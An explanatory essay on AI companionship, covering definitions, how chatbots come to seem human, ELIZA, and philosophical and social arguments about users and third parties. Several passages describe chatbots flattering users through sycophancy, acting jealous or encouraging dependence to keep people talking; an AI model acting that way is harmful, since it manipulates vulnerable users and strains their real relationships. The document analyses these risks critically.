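# Should people care about AI companionship? Attachment to human-like machines and its social effects

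## What AI companionship is and what the dispute is about

AI companionship is the use of chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language by text or voice, for friendship, emotional support or romance. Nearly all current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next word of a text. Some people talk to a chatbot daily for months, as they would to a friend, and some call it a partner. Critics worry that users end up lonelier, that friends and families lose out, and that a few users come to serious harm. Others see an inexpensive comfort or a hobby, and don't understand the concern. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use "AI companion" to mean several things and have different questions in mind when they ask whether it is bad.

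### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support or romance. Replika, one of the best-known apps, lets each user shape a character's looks and personality. Character.AI offers many characters, some fictional and some imitating real people. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which also counts mentorship and family roles as companionship, describes features beyond the chat window. Replika users can project the companion into their own room in augmented reality, and Kindroid users can create a circle of characters. After a conversation passes fifty exchanges, Nika AI produces a journal entry in which the companion recounts the conversation and its supposed feelings about it.

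A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that is sold for many tasks and that some people also use for company. In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin classifies systems by purpose, using "social AI" for those that exist mainly to meet social needs and "indirect" social use for making friends with a tutoring bot, a therapy bot or ChatGPT. Shevlin also excluded ChatGPT because it could hold too little of a long conversation to keep up a relationship, but that reason is weaker now that assistants have memory features as well. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same kind of software, so only a companion's relational purpose, and the settings that serve it, distinguish the two.

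A chatbot's intended purpose is an unreliable test of whether it is a companion, though, because people can use it for something else. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots are becoming more popular as companions, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some people form a bond unintentionally while using them to get work done.

Lawmakers have tried other tests. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, game characters that can talk only about their game, and simple voice-command speakers. Under that wording, an assistant with a good memory may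 well count, whatever its maker calls it. New York's law also refers to whether a system retains the user's history and starts conversations unprompted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, this makes California's definition slightly broader.

The choice of definition matters for evidence as well as for law. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that includes personal advice and role-play. A survey using this broad definition will find far more companionship than one limited to girlfriends and boyfriends on Replika.

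### How a chatbot comes to seem like someone

Most of the effect starts with language. Language models train on text full of people reporting what they feel, remember and want, so a model that predicts such text well will also produce sentences that begin "I feel" and "I remember". Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?* (a different paper from Shevlin's), contrast this with older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose designers wrote every joke and pleasantry by hand. A language model's human manner can be a by-product of training, and a developer who wants a chatbot to sound like a machine has to work at it.

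In a second stage of training, human raters compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict what raters will like, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Raters tend to like replies that are warm and attentive or that agree with the person asking, so this process can produce a friendly chatbot even if nobody intended one. Taken too far, it produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

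A companion also has a persona. The developer or the user writes a description of a character (a name, a history, a way of talking), and the software places it before the conversation so that the model continues the text in character. Developers can write relationship-seeking behaviour into the description, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. With a different description, the same model might be used for an unrelated task, such as preparing tax returns.

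A model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app supplies the character's memory. It saves earlier messages, or notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. A user who mentions a job interview on Tuesday may then get a question about it on Thursday.

Voice and interface add smaller cues. Akbulut and colleagues review research on voice assistants in which a realistic voice produced more emotional trust and a stronger sense of someone being present than a synthetic one. They also point to emojis, the "typing" icon borrowed from private messaging, and the chat window itself, which suggests a conversational partner.

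The last ingredient is availability that no friend can match. A chatbot replies within seconds, even at four in the morning, for as long as the user likes, and it has no troubles of its own to discuss. Much of the dispute is over whether this is good for users.

### Why people respond

These features are part of the product. Anthropomorphism is a person's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* argues for distinguishing the two. People vary a great deal in how readily they anthropomorphize. The most widely used explanation is the three-factor theory that the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in *Psychological Review* in 2007.

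According to the theory, people draw on their knowledge of human beings to understand anything that acts, because that is their earliest and richest knowledge of how an agent works. Human-like cues bring this knowledge to mind more readily. Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, gives eyes and a voice as examples of cues that are enough to do this. Fluent conversation is surely a stronger cue than either.

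The theory also includes effectance motivation, which is people's wish to understand, predict and manage the things they deal with. They are most likely to explain something in human terms when it is hard to understand, as a chatbot is, because its replies vary and its workings are opaque. "It's trying to cheer me up" is a much quicker explanation than one based on word probabilities, and it often predicts the next reply quite well.

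The need for company, or sociality motivation, is the part most relevant to companions. People who lack connection to others should be readier to find it in things. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment in which people told to expect a lonely future attributed more mind to technological devices. Akbulut and colleagues cite another in which people made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human-like. But Guingrich and Graziano also cite work in which anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and they note that people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and stop seeking contact. The tendency to humanise machines may therefore depend on wanting connection rather than on lacking it.

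It is unclear how many users sincerely believe that their AI companions have feelings. A child who says that a teddy bear is sad is usually playing, and Shevlin calls this kind of attribution ironic rather than sincere. A user who treats Replika as an interactive game runs fewer risks than one who thinks that Replika loves them back. Shevlin suspects that many users are sincere, and cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT has experiences. But partly agreeing with a survey item is weak evidence that someone holds a belief they would act on. People may also respond socially to machines without such a belief, since laboratory studies since the 1990s have found people being polite to ordinary computers that they knew were computers.

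### ELIZA

The first chatbot had almost none of the features above, which is why people still discuss it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. "I am very unhappy these days" contains "I am", so the program could put whatever followed into the frame "How long have you been ...", regardless of meaning. Some keywords ranked above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular person in mind, and the program could then ask who. If it found no keyword, it typed a filler such as "Please go on" or occasionally used its only form of memory, bringing back an earlier remark with the words "Earlier you said your ...".

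Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. He chose this role because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that speakers credit their partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning that the speakers themselves contribute.

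Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. "A certain danger lurks there", Weizenbaum wrote of the illusion of understanding. In 1966 he worried mostly that people would trust a computer's output when making decisions. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he worried about intimacy. Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce the passage in which his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

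The anecdote is too weak to support that conclusion. Only Weizenbaum's account of it survives. Berry and Ciston once wondered whether the secretary was a composite of several users, although they later came to believe that they had identified her. Asking for privacy does not show that she was deluded. ELIZA's conversations were printed on paper, as *The Limits of Computation* mentions, so anyone standing nearby could read them, and people may want privacy when they write in a diary too. The story does make it plausible that people will confide in a machine they know to be a machine, even a very simple one.

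### Bonds, loneliness and how researchers measure them

Psychology had terms for one-sided and dependent bonds long before chatbots. A parasocial relationship is a bond that only one side feels. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term in 1956 to describe how audiences felt they knew radio and television hosts. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because a chatbot, unlike a television host, answers every message and adapts to the person writing. But if the chatbot feels nothing, the bond is still one-sided, though perhaps harder to recognise as one-sided.

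Attachment is a more specific idea, which John Bowlby developed from studies of infants and their caregivers. An attached person seeks closeness and comfort from one particular person and is distressed by separation. Someone who turns to one particular chatbot character when frightened, and grieves when it disappears, might fit that description, but liking a chatbot or using it a lot is not enough. Emotional dependence, as questionnaires measure it, means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it.

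Loneliness is the painful sense of having less connection than one wants. People can be alone without feeling lonely, or feel lonely while married, so researchers have to ask them how they feel. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, has 20 items. In the version that Guingrich and Graziano used, people rated statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 (never feeling this way) to 3 (often feeling this way), and the researchers combined the answers into a single score. Because questionnaires differ in length and scoring, studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores in a group are spread around their average. If the SD on a loneliness scale were 12 points, a fall of 3 points would be 0.25 SD.

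If heavy users of AI companions are lonelier than light users, that correlation has at least three possible explanations. The chatbot may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as illness or a lost job, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the condition caused the difference.

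Guingrich and Graziano's study includes both a randomised trial and a correlation. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant difference in social health or relationships between the groups. Within the chatbot group, people who saw more humanity in Replika also reported a larger impact on their social lives. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to anthropomorphise the chatbot. The score also measured only the size of the impact, counting help and harm alike. The trial's results may tell us little about someone who chose a companion and talks to it every evening for a year, since its participants were paid volunteers asked to chat for ten minutes a day.

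### Four questions in one

Arguments about AI companions tend to shift between the user's welfare, other people's welfare, the treatment of the machine and the worst cases. A person can consistently worry about one of these and not the others. Rules also mix them together. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an account of China's new measures, lists inducing emotional dependency and undermining users' real-world relationships as a single prohibition, although the first harms the user and the harm from the second falls partly on the people around them.

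Whether AI companionship is good for the user depends on the alternative and on what "good" means. An evening with a chatbot may be worse than one with a friend but better than one spent brooding. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) reports Robert and Linda Sparrow's view that a relationship can be meaningful only between beings capable of concern for each other. If they are right, a contented user may still be missing something that no wellbeing questionnaire will detect. Anyone who says the effect on users is not worth caring about is therefore claiming both that users do no worse over time than they would have otherwise, and that a one-sided relationship is either no loss in itself or a loss that an adult may choose.

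**Does it harm anyone else?** The main worry is displacement, meaning that users give a chatbot time or effort they would otherwise have given to people. A user could be happy while talking less to a spouse and calling friends less often. It would be reasonable not to worry if the time came from television and scrolling, and if users remained as patient with other people, and as available to them, as before. Evidence that users feel fine does not show whether others are harmed, because those others are not the people surveyed.

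**Does it matter how people treat machines?** It could matter because of carry-over effects, where the way someone interacts with a machine changes how they treat people. Somebody who spends hours giving orders to an endlessly compliant partner might come to expect the same compliance at home. It could also matter if the machine itself can be owed anything. Nyholm et al. describe a split between philosophers who think this depends on what a machine is or can do and those who look to how people relate to it. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems are conscious, but calls the foundation for such claims fragile. Dismissing the whole matter requires believing both that being rude to a chatbot doesn't affect how someone treats people and that the chatbot can't be wronged, and many people who accept the second claim doubt the first.

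**Are there rare, grave harms?** These include suicides and delusions in which a chatbot may have played a part. Averages are nearly useless for detecting them. If a harm affected one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 participants would almost certainly include no case of it. But it would affect about 200 people among 20 million users, a number that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests some companions have reached. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason not to care about these harms. A better reason would be evidence that they are no more common among users than among similar people who never used a chatbot, or that no reasonable precaution by the companies would have prevented them.

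## Arguments about whether a machine companion is good for its user

Suppose a 79-year-old widower can no longer manage the stairs to the street. A carer comes in the mornings and his daughter phones on Sundays. Every night, when nobody else is available, he spends an hour or two talking to a chatbot about football, his late wife and whatever he has been reading. He used to repair telephone exchanges, and he knows he is talking to software.

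Philosophers and psychologists have offered several reasons to think that these evenings are bad for him, or at least worth less than they feel. Some are predictions that evidence could disprove, such as that he will lose interest in the Sunday call. Others are about the value of the evenings themselves, and would still apply if he slept better and missed his wife less. The fact that a chatbot can't love anybody, for example, doesn't show that talking to one makes people lonelier.

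### Comfort that depends on a mistake

In 2002 Sony was selling AIBO, a plastic robot dog, and promotional material promised "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that such robots could keep lonely old people company. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called that hope misguided and unethical. He granted that a good enough robot might one day produce every feeling that a real pet does. His objection was to what those feelings would rest on:

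1. A robot pet feels nothing, so it cannot love its owner or be glad of his company.
2. The owner gets the most important benefits of having a pet only if he believes, consciously or not, that it can.
3. People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately, and especially not to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship because of a delusion.
4. So the owner should avoid such a bond, and it is wrong to design or give someone a robot in the hope of creating one.

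Sparrow criticizes the owner only mildly. He calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one, allows that some self-deception does people good, and thinks it over-dramatic to call the owner's conduct unethical. He puts most of the blame on the makers. In his view, relatives who give an old man a robot dog to amuse him, as they might give him a television, do nothing wrong unless they hope or foresee that he will come to love it.

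Sparrow's objection seems not to apply to the widower, because he doesn't believe that the chatbot cares about him. But Sparrow expected most owners to know that their pet was a robot, and argued that if they still loved it as they would a real animal, they must hold mistaken beliefs subconsciously. This claim is very hard to test, because a man who says he isn't fooled still counts as subconsciously fooled, and the only evidence for it is his affection. *Are friends electric?* mentions a ceremony that a Buddhist temple in Japan held in 2015 for AIBO robot dogs due to be dismantled. The owners were clearly attached to the dogs, but the ceremony can't show whether anyone present thought they had ever felt anything.

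A simpler explanation of the affection is that people have real feelings about things they don't believe. Someone can cry at a film without believing, even unconsciously, that the heroine exists. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses this comparison with fiction to examine Sparrow's charge. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, uses a similar idea to distinguish between users. On this view, those who believe they are friends with a robot are deluded, while those who only imagine it are playing make-believe. Hornsby thinks that neither is inherently bad and that such bonds may be of significant value to some people, although they are worth less than human friendships and would have no place in an ideal life. The widower could accept this view and still continue as he is, because his life is far from ideal.

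A user who knows that the machine doesn't understand him may not always keep that in mind. Late at night, after a reply that seems to catch exactly what he meant about his wife, he may half believe that something understood him. The strength of the deception argument depends on how often this happens to users who would normally say they know better, which is an empirical question.

Sparrow has another argument that doesn't depend on a false belief. He says that feelings have proper objects, and that the feelings that suit a robot are the ones that would suit a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. Anything warmer, in his view, is sentimentality and adds nothing to a life. To support this, he imagines connecting aged grandparents to a virtual-reality machine, so that they seem to attend dances and go skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. He thinks few people would accept this,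 even if the grandparents knew about the simulation and preferred it. He also argues that if happiness needn't rest on the truth, it would be simpler to give lonely old people opiates.

This argument would hold however much better the widower felt. But it applies to less of his evening than it seems to. The grandparents never really ski, whereas he really does remember his wedding, put it into words and learn who won the 1953 Cup final (if the chatbot gets it right). He still lacks a listener. Some of the horror surely also comes from the machine taking up the grandparents' whole lives, while the widower can spend an hour or two with the chatbot at night and still have his Sunday call.

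### Novels, pets and prayer

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't make it as harmless as a novel. Few people worry about a reader who grieves for Anna Karenina. Unlike a chatbot, a novel ends, and it doesn't answer readers, use their names or ask about their health. The reader is also in touch with Tolstoy, a person who had something to say.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, distinguishes chatbots from harmless pretending. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Turkle's new book of the same name, quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". Naming one's car is different, in Turkle's view, because the owner projects personhood onto it. Her claim about the word "I" is too strong in the widower's case, since first-person novels use it throughout and deceive no one. But her contrast with the car matters. A car owner does all the pretending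 and can stop at any time, while the widower has to keep in mind that he is talking to a machine even though every reply suggests otherwise, because someone designed the product to talk that way. This is an objection to the design, and a company could meet it by making the chatbot sound less like a person, without ending the widower's evenings with it.

A pet is less likely than a chatbot to mislead its owner. Arnet (2025) points out in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?* that a dog never pretends to be human. A dog also has experiences, so it can share a walk with its owner in a way that AIBO, a robot dog, can't share anything. But people may read too much into animals as well. Sparrow believes that dogs can be honest, brave and devoted, though he admits that a long tradition in philosophy and science regards such talk as sentimental. If that tradition is right, millions of dog owners are somewhat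 deluded about the main relationship in their homes. Hardly anyone would want to take their dogs away for that reason, so accurate belief can't be the only thing that matters.

Prayer is the most awkward comparison. Suppose the widower's neighbour prays every night. If God doesn't exist, she is more mistaken than the widower, because she believes that someone is listening and he doesn't. An atheist who took Sparrow's duty seriously should therefore object to her prayers more than to his chatbot. Most atheists wouldn't, which suggests that they too regard the duty as weak, or that they see other value in prayer. Prayer often comes with a congregation, some of whom may visit, and with demands on the person who prays. Baggot (2025), writing as a Catholic in *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, warns against making gods of systems that seem all-knowing, always present and all-loving,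 and recommends the Church's sacraments and communal life as a counterbalance. The widower is unlikely to worship his chatbot, but he does lack a congregation.

### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

A man with no illusions may still lack a friend. The usual argument that a machine can't be one starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. In the last kind, each friend wishes the other well for the other's own sake. John Danaher, a philosopher who rejects the argument, set it out in a 2017 essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies):

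1. A virtue friendship needs shared values and concerns, honesty about oneself, a roughly equal footing and a variety of shared circumstances.
2. A robot can't meet all of these conditions, mainly because it has no inner life to share.
3. So a robot can't be a virtue friend.

Danaher replies that people can't observe their human friends' inner lives either. They can judge a friend only by behaviour, and if consistent behaviour is enough for human friends, it would be arbitrary to ask more of a machine that behaves equally well. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he concludes that robots can plausibly be virtue friends.

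The reply fails to distinguish friendship from the evidence for it. A disease is not the same thing as its symptoms, even when a doctor has only the symptoms to go on. When someone's devoted friend turns out to have been after the inheritance all along, people say he was never really a friend, however well he had behaved.

In the Oxford prize essay *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Prvulovich (2025) adds that behaviour isn't the only evidence. People know from their own case that humans have feelings, and they know roughly how a language model produces its sentences. An audience doesn't believe in an actor's grief, even when it looks real, because they know he is acting. Similarly, the widower isn't deluded because he knows what the chatbot is, but that knowledge also removes Danaher's reason for calling it his friend. This argument depends on a judgement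 that predicting words is, as Prvulovich puts it, the wrong sort of material for feelings. Most people would agree, but nobody has a settled theory of what the right material is.

Danaher's reply also has a sociological version. Its supporters cite Erving Goffman, who compared everyday conduct to acting on a stage. A waiter smiles whether or not he likes the customer, and friends also tell white lies and feign interest. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, draws the opposite lesson from the same research. People who hide something about themselves to avoid discrimination tend to stop hiding it when they want to make a friend. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at work might tell a friend about his life. Friends disclose true things about themselves, but a chatbot has no life to disclose, so if the widower describes his wedding, any wedding it describes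 in return is made up.

*The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* maintains that people should not befriend machines even if they have inner lives, because someone would probably have engineered them to care. This objection would still apply if Danaher waited for such machines.

His better reply, which he considers by far the more important one, is that a friendship can fall short of the ideal and still be worth having. Someone can enjoy playing with a regular tennis partner who lies about his job and family. Likewise, if the widower's chatbot is good company, it doesn't much matter that Aristotle would rank it low. Helen Ryland reaches a similar position in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021). She argues that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already have some degree of it with robots.

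Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, think that both sides have been looking at the wrong half of the relationship. They agree that software doesn't love its user, but their main argument is about whether the user can be a friend to the software:

1. Being a friend to someone means caring about their good for their own sake.
2. This makes sense only if they have a good of their own, meaning that they can do well or badly in a way that doesn't come down to someone else's purposes.
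3. A chatbot has no such good.
4. So nobody who understands what a chatbot is can be a friend to it.

They explain the second premise by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, just as cyanide is bad for a camel. But whether a car is in good condition depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life, however people use it. A person can therefore want a camel to thrive for the camel's sake. It would be hard to understand someone who claimed to maintain a car purely for the car's sake, with no interest in driving it, admiring it or remembering who built it.

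An obvious objection is that users are fond of the character, not the program that produces it. Lott and Hasselberger respond with the example of Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. When Lamentbot works properly, the character is miserable, and a virus that made the character cheerful would cause a fault in the software. So what is good for the character differs from what is good for the software. But they argue that the character is also a tool, because people designed it for a purpose, and that any good it has is fictional, like Harry Potter's.

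This objection gets stronger when the user knows the facts, while most objections to AI companions get weaker. Lott and Hasselberger compare caring with fear, which involves seeing something as dangerous. A man who insists that a water bottle is perfectly safe and that he is terrified of it has something wrong with him, but it isn't ordinary fear. Similarly, the widower can't coherently worry about how his chatbot is getting on, because he understands what it is, even if it makes him feel better.

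This may take little away from the widower, who may never have claimed that the chatbot was his friend. Lott and Hasselberger allow that he could treat it as a fictional character or a work of art. They also accept that companions may benefit some people, though they expect the benefits to be limited. Their stronger point is that people thrive by loving as well as by being loved. If the widower nursed his wife for the last six years of her life, he may miss being needed at least as much as being comforted, and a chatbot can't need him the way a cat could.

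However, they go too far in calling a technological fix for loneliness a conceptual confusion. They argue that only genuine friendship solves loneliness and that a mere tool can't be a friend. But loneliness is a feeling, and a tool might relieve it without providing a friend, much as a hearing aid relieves isolation. Trials are needed to find out whether a chatbot does relieve it. Their worry that a companion that exists only for its user encourages self-absorption may well be right, but it also needs testing, because the argument about camels and cars can't establish it.

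### Learning to expect less

Turkle's second argument is a forecast. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she thinks life on screens had already given people "companionship without the demands of friendship" and accustomed them to treating programs as people. Chatbots add "pretend empathy", which comes from text on the internet and not from having lived. Turkle observed in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024) that many people find it fairly satisfying. According to Turkle's website, they then begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough", and they redefine care and intimacy as whatever a machine can offer. As a result, they expect less of each other and of themselves.

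The doubtful step in Turkle's argument is from being satisfied with a machine companion to expecting less of people. People can enjoy instant coffee for years without forgetting what real coffee tastes like. Other critics predict nearly the reverse, that users of an endlessly patient companion will come to expect too much of people. Both could be right if users came to want less understanding and more convenience from other people, but a researcher testing Turkle's claim would have to decide which expectation to measure.

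The widower seems unlikely to be harmed in the way Turkle describes, because he knows from a long marriage what it is like to be understood by someone who is sometimes fed up with him. A fourteen-year-old who learned about intimacy from a chatbot would have nothing to compare it with. Still, Turkle could turn out to be right about the widower too. If after two years he said that the chatbot understood him just as his wife had, he would have lost something, even if he felt wonderful. Her argument therefore depends on facts about what he has come to think closeness is, which his mood wouldn't reveal.

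### Whether loneliness does useful work

In a 2025 *New Yorker* essay, Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, both defended AI companions and worried about them. *In the News* (Pereira, 2025) summarises the worry. Loneliness is "a little like a toothache of the soul" because it gets people to act. It can push them to text a friend, turn up for brunch or open a dating app, and to try harder with the people already in their lives by managing their tempers and taking a real interest. If a chatbot takes the pain away without any of this happening, the person may feel more comfortable but be worse off.

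Toothache is useful to someone who can get to a dentist, but someone who can't is better off with a painkiller. Much of the widower's loneliness prompts him to do things he can't do, since he can't go to brunch and many of his friends are dead. But he could still ring a brother he fell out with, or ask a charity for a weekly visitor. On Bloom's view, whether the chatbot is bad for him depends on whether he would have made those calls on the nights when he talks to it instead. If he has been miserable for four years and never picked up the phone, his loneliness isn't working as a signal to seek company.

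Bloom himself makes much the same exception. In an interview with Nautilus, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits, and a chatbot that would talk with them for hours however often they repeated themselves. "What could be better?" he asks. He also gives a reason for concern unrelated to pain. He says people need friction from others who disagree with them and don't want to hear every story. He fears that constant flattery does real damage, particularly to the young.

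Having people disagree with you still matters at 79. Suppose the widower complains that his daughter only calls out of duty. An old friend might tell him he is being ridiculous, because she has two jobs. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with him, and he would then be colder to her on Sunday. This harm would depend on how the company had designed the chatbot, and a better design could avoid it.

Bloom mentions one drawback that no improvement to current chatbots would remove. A chatbot isn't conscious, so its user misses the intrinsic value of dealing with a real person. But the widower misses this only if he would otherwise have been with someone, so the drawback doesn't apply if he would have spent the evening alone.

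### Sotala's defence

In *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023), the writer Kaj Sotala argues instead that easing loneliness may make people more likely to seek company. Sotala discloses that he works for a company that makes coaching chatbots, though not the kind he would expect anyone to fall in love with. He compares emotional needs to hunger. A starving person can think only of food, while someone who has eaten can wait. If a chatbot eases a person's loneliness, rejection becomes less frightening, so the person may be more willing to approach people and more patient with them. Very lonely people may not be looking for company anyway, because they have given up hope of finding it.

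Sotala and Bloom disagree here about a fact. Bloom thinks relief leads people to make less effort with others, while Sotala thinks it can lead them to make more. Sotala's best example is a married man called Scott, whose chatbot "Sarina" was so supportive that he wanted to treat his wife the same way. He believes this kept his family together. One man's opinion of his own marriage is weak evidence, and his wife might describe it differently. Both effects may also be real, with some people making less effort and others making more.

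Sotala's answer to the charge that the support is fake is stronger. He says much of the benefit of talking to someone comes from putting one's own thoughts in order. Good listeners often say little. People who keep a journal get some of the benefit with no listener, and in one kind of therapy people learn to give themselves the understanding they lacked as children. None of this requires a false belief about who is listening, so it contradicts Sparrow's claim that the important benefits depend on a delusion. Sotala's argument probably applies to the widower's nights talking about his wife, but it doesn't apply to a wish for somebody to notice if he failed to turn up.

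He also suggests that a companion needn't compete with human partners, any more than a pet does. It may be more like the characters novelists imagine, and novelists still marry and have children. Philip Pullman, for example, has described negotiating with his character Mrs Coulter to get her to spend time in a cave. Sotala found that using Character.AI felt like machine-assisted creative writing, partly because he could choose among several replies. That fits one way of using a chatbot, but a lonely man who takes whichever reply comes first may be doing something rather different.

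The weakest step in Sotala's argument is his confidence that people will notice what a chatbot can't give them. He says they will find it frustrating to use a chatbot for something they need a human for, and will look elsewhere. But a chatbot might dull a need without meeting it, and the person might not notice. Turkle disagrees with Sotala on this point, since she thinks people stop noticing. Studies that follow the same users for a long time could show who is closer to the truth.

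Danaher writes that care can make people unequal, because one depends on the other's goodwill, and that a robot that took over some of the helping might let them meet more as friends. If the widower has already complained to the chatbot about his hip on Saturday night, he may ask his daughter about her week on Sunday, or he may have nothing left to say to her. Whether she gains or loses is a separate question from whether the evenings are good for him.

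### His own choice, and no one else to talk to

Many people would find this discussion intrusive. They would say that a competent adult who understands what he is doing and harms no one else may spend his evenings as he likes. The widower is such an adult, so how he spends his evenings is nobody else's business.

This is a very strong argument against stopping or shaming him, and it would hold even if the chatbot did him no good. But it can't show that the chatbot is good for him. Adults are also free to watch television until two in the morning. A friend who thought he was wasting his evenings could say so and still respect his right to spend them that way. Lott and Hasselberger say explicitly that they don't mean to criticise the people who use companions.

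The argument also requires the widower to know more than that he is talking to software. Coggins points out that companion robots almost always send what people tell them to their manufacturers, and an app may do the same. The widower may not know who can read what he has typed about his wife, or whether the company designed the chatbot to make him reluctant to say goodnight. If it did, his staying up to talk is poor evidence that he wants to.

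The argument that chatbots help people who have no one else is more persuasive. Nearly every objection above compares the chatbot with a friend, but the widower has no friend to talk to at ten at night. His alternatives are the television and his own thoughts, and the chatbot may be better than either even if it is worth much less than a friend. Sparrow's complaint about misdirected feeling is the main exception, since he thinks affection for a robot adds nothing to a life. Someone who agrees with him could consistently tell the widower to watch television instead, but that is a lot to ask of a lonely man when Sparrow himself calls the duty involved weak.

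The widower's isolation could be changed, though. Sparrow thought it perverse to respond to old people's isolation by inventing robots when society could give them more chances to meet people. Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, predicted that economic pressure would make robots in aged care a reason to reduce human contact. Arnet remarks that nobody seriously proposes pet rocks or imaginary friends as a solution to loneliness, and that a surge in their popularity would look more like a symptom of it. If the local council cancelled the widower's weekly visitor because he had a chatbot, he would have been better off if nobody had invented it. He would still have no reason to switch it off that night, because that wouldn't bring the visitor back.

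## Arguments about costs to other people and to society

The case for leaving the widower alone assumed that his evenings harmed nobody else. But AI companions can harm other people even when every user chooses sensibly. Suppose ten neighbours are in the habit of dropping in on each other, and one of them gets an AI companion and drops in less often. He gains three points of enjoyment a week (the figures are invented), while each of the other nine loses half a point because they see less of him. Together they lose four and a half points. If all ten get AI companions, each gains three points from his own and loses four and a half because the other nine are less available, so everyone ends up one and a half points worse off. No neighbour can fix this by giving up his chatbot alone, because the others would still be at home with theirs.

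Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in a choice an externality. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) trace many possible costs of this kind, as well as harms to users. They link each harm to a trait of the chatbot, and the trait to its causes. For example, a company that trains its companion to keep people talking may end up with one that acts jealous, and a user may then cancel evenings out for fear of upsetting it. They count something as a harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would have been with no companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. They acknowledge that most of the links are guesses, but researchers could test them one at a time.

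### A smaller pool

The neighbours lose out only if chats replace visits. In the comments on Sotala's defence of chatbot romance, one reader argued that if many people have chatbot partners, fewer will look for human ones. Those still looking will have less choice, so they may turn to chatbots too.

Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers. A woman is looking for a partner in a town with 100 single men, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that she and any one of them would suit each other. The chance that at least one would be a match is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If half the men form relationships with chatbots and stop looking, her chance falls to 64%. Half the women may also stop looking, which leaves her with fewer rivals, but the man who would have suited her may be among those who left. If ten more men then decide that looking isn't worth the trouble at such odds, her chance falls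 to 55%.

Her loss depends largely on which men leave. If those 50 men had already given up on dating, she has lost nobody. If Sotala is right that easing loneliness makes rejection less frightening, some of them may return to dating. Sotala also suggests that people in bad relationships might demand better treatment if they knew that even a chatbot would be an improvement. Their partners might be worse off, but it would be hard to count that against the chatbot.

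Design can also make an AI companion harder to share than a television, which two people can watch together. Knox and colleagues point out that a companion works best for someone on their own if it can't tell several people apart or remember them separately.

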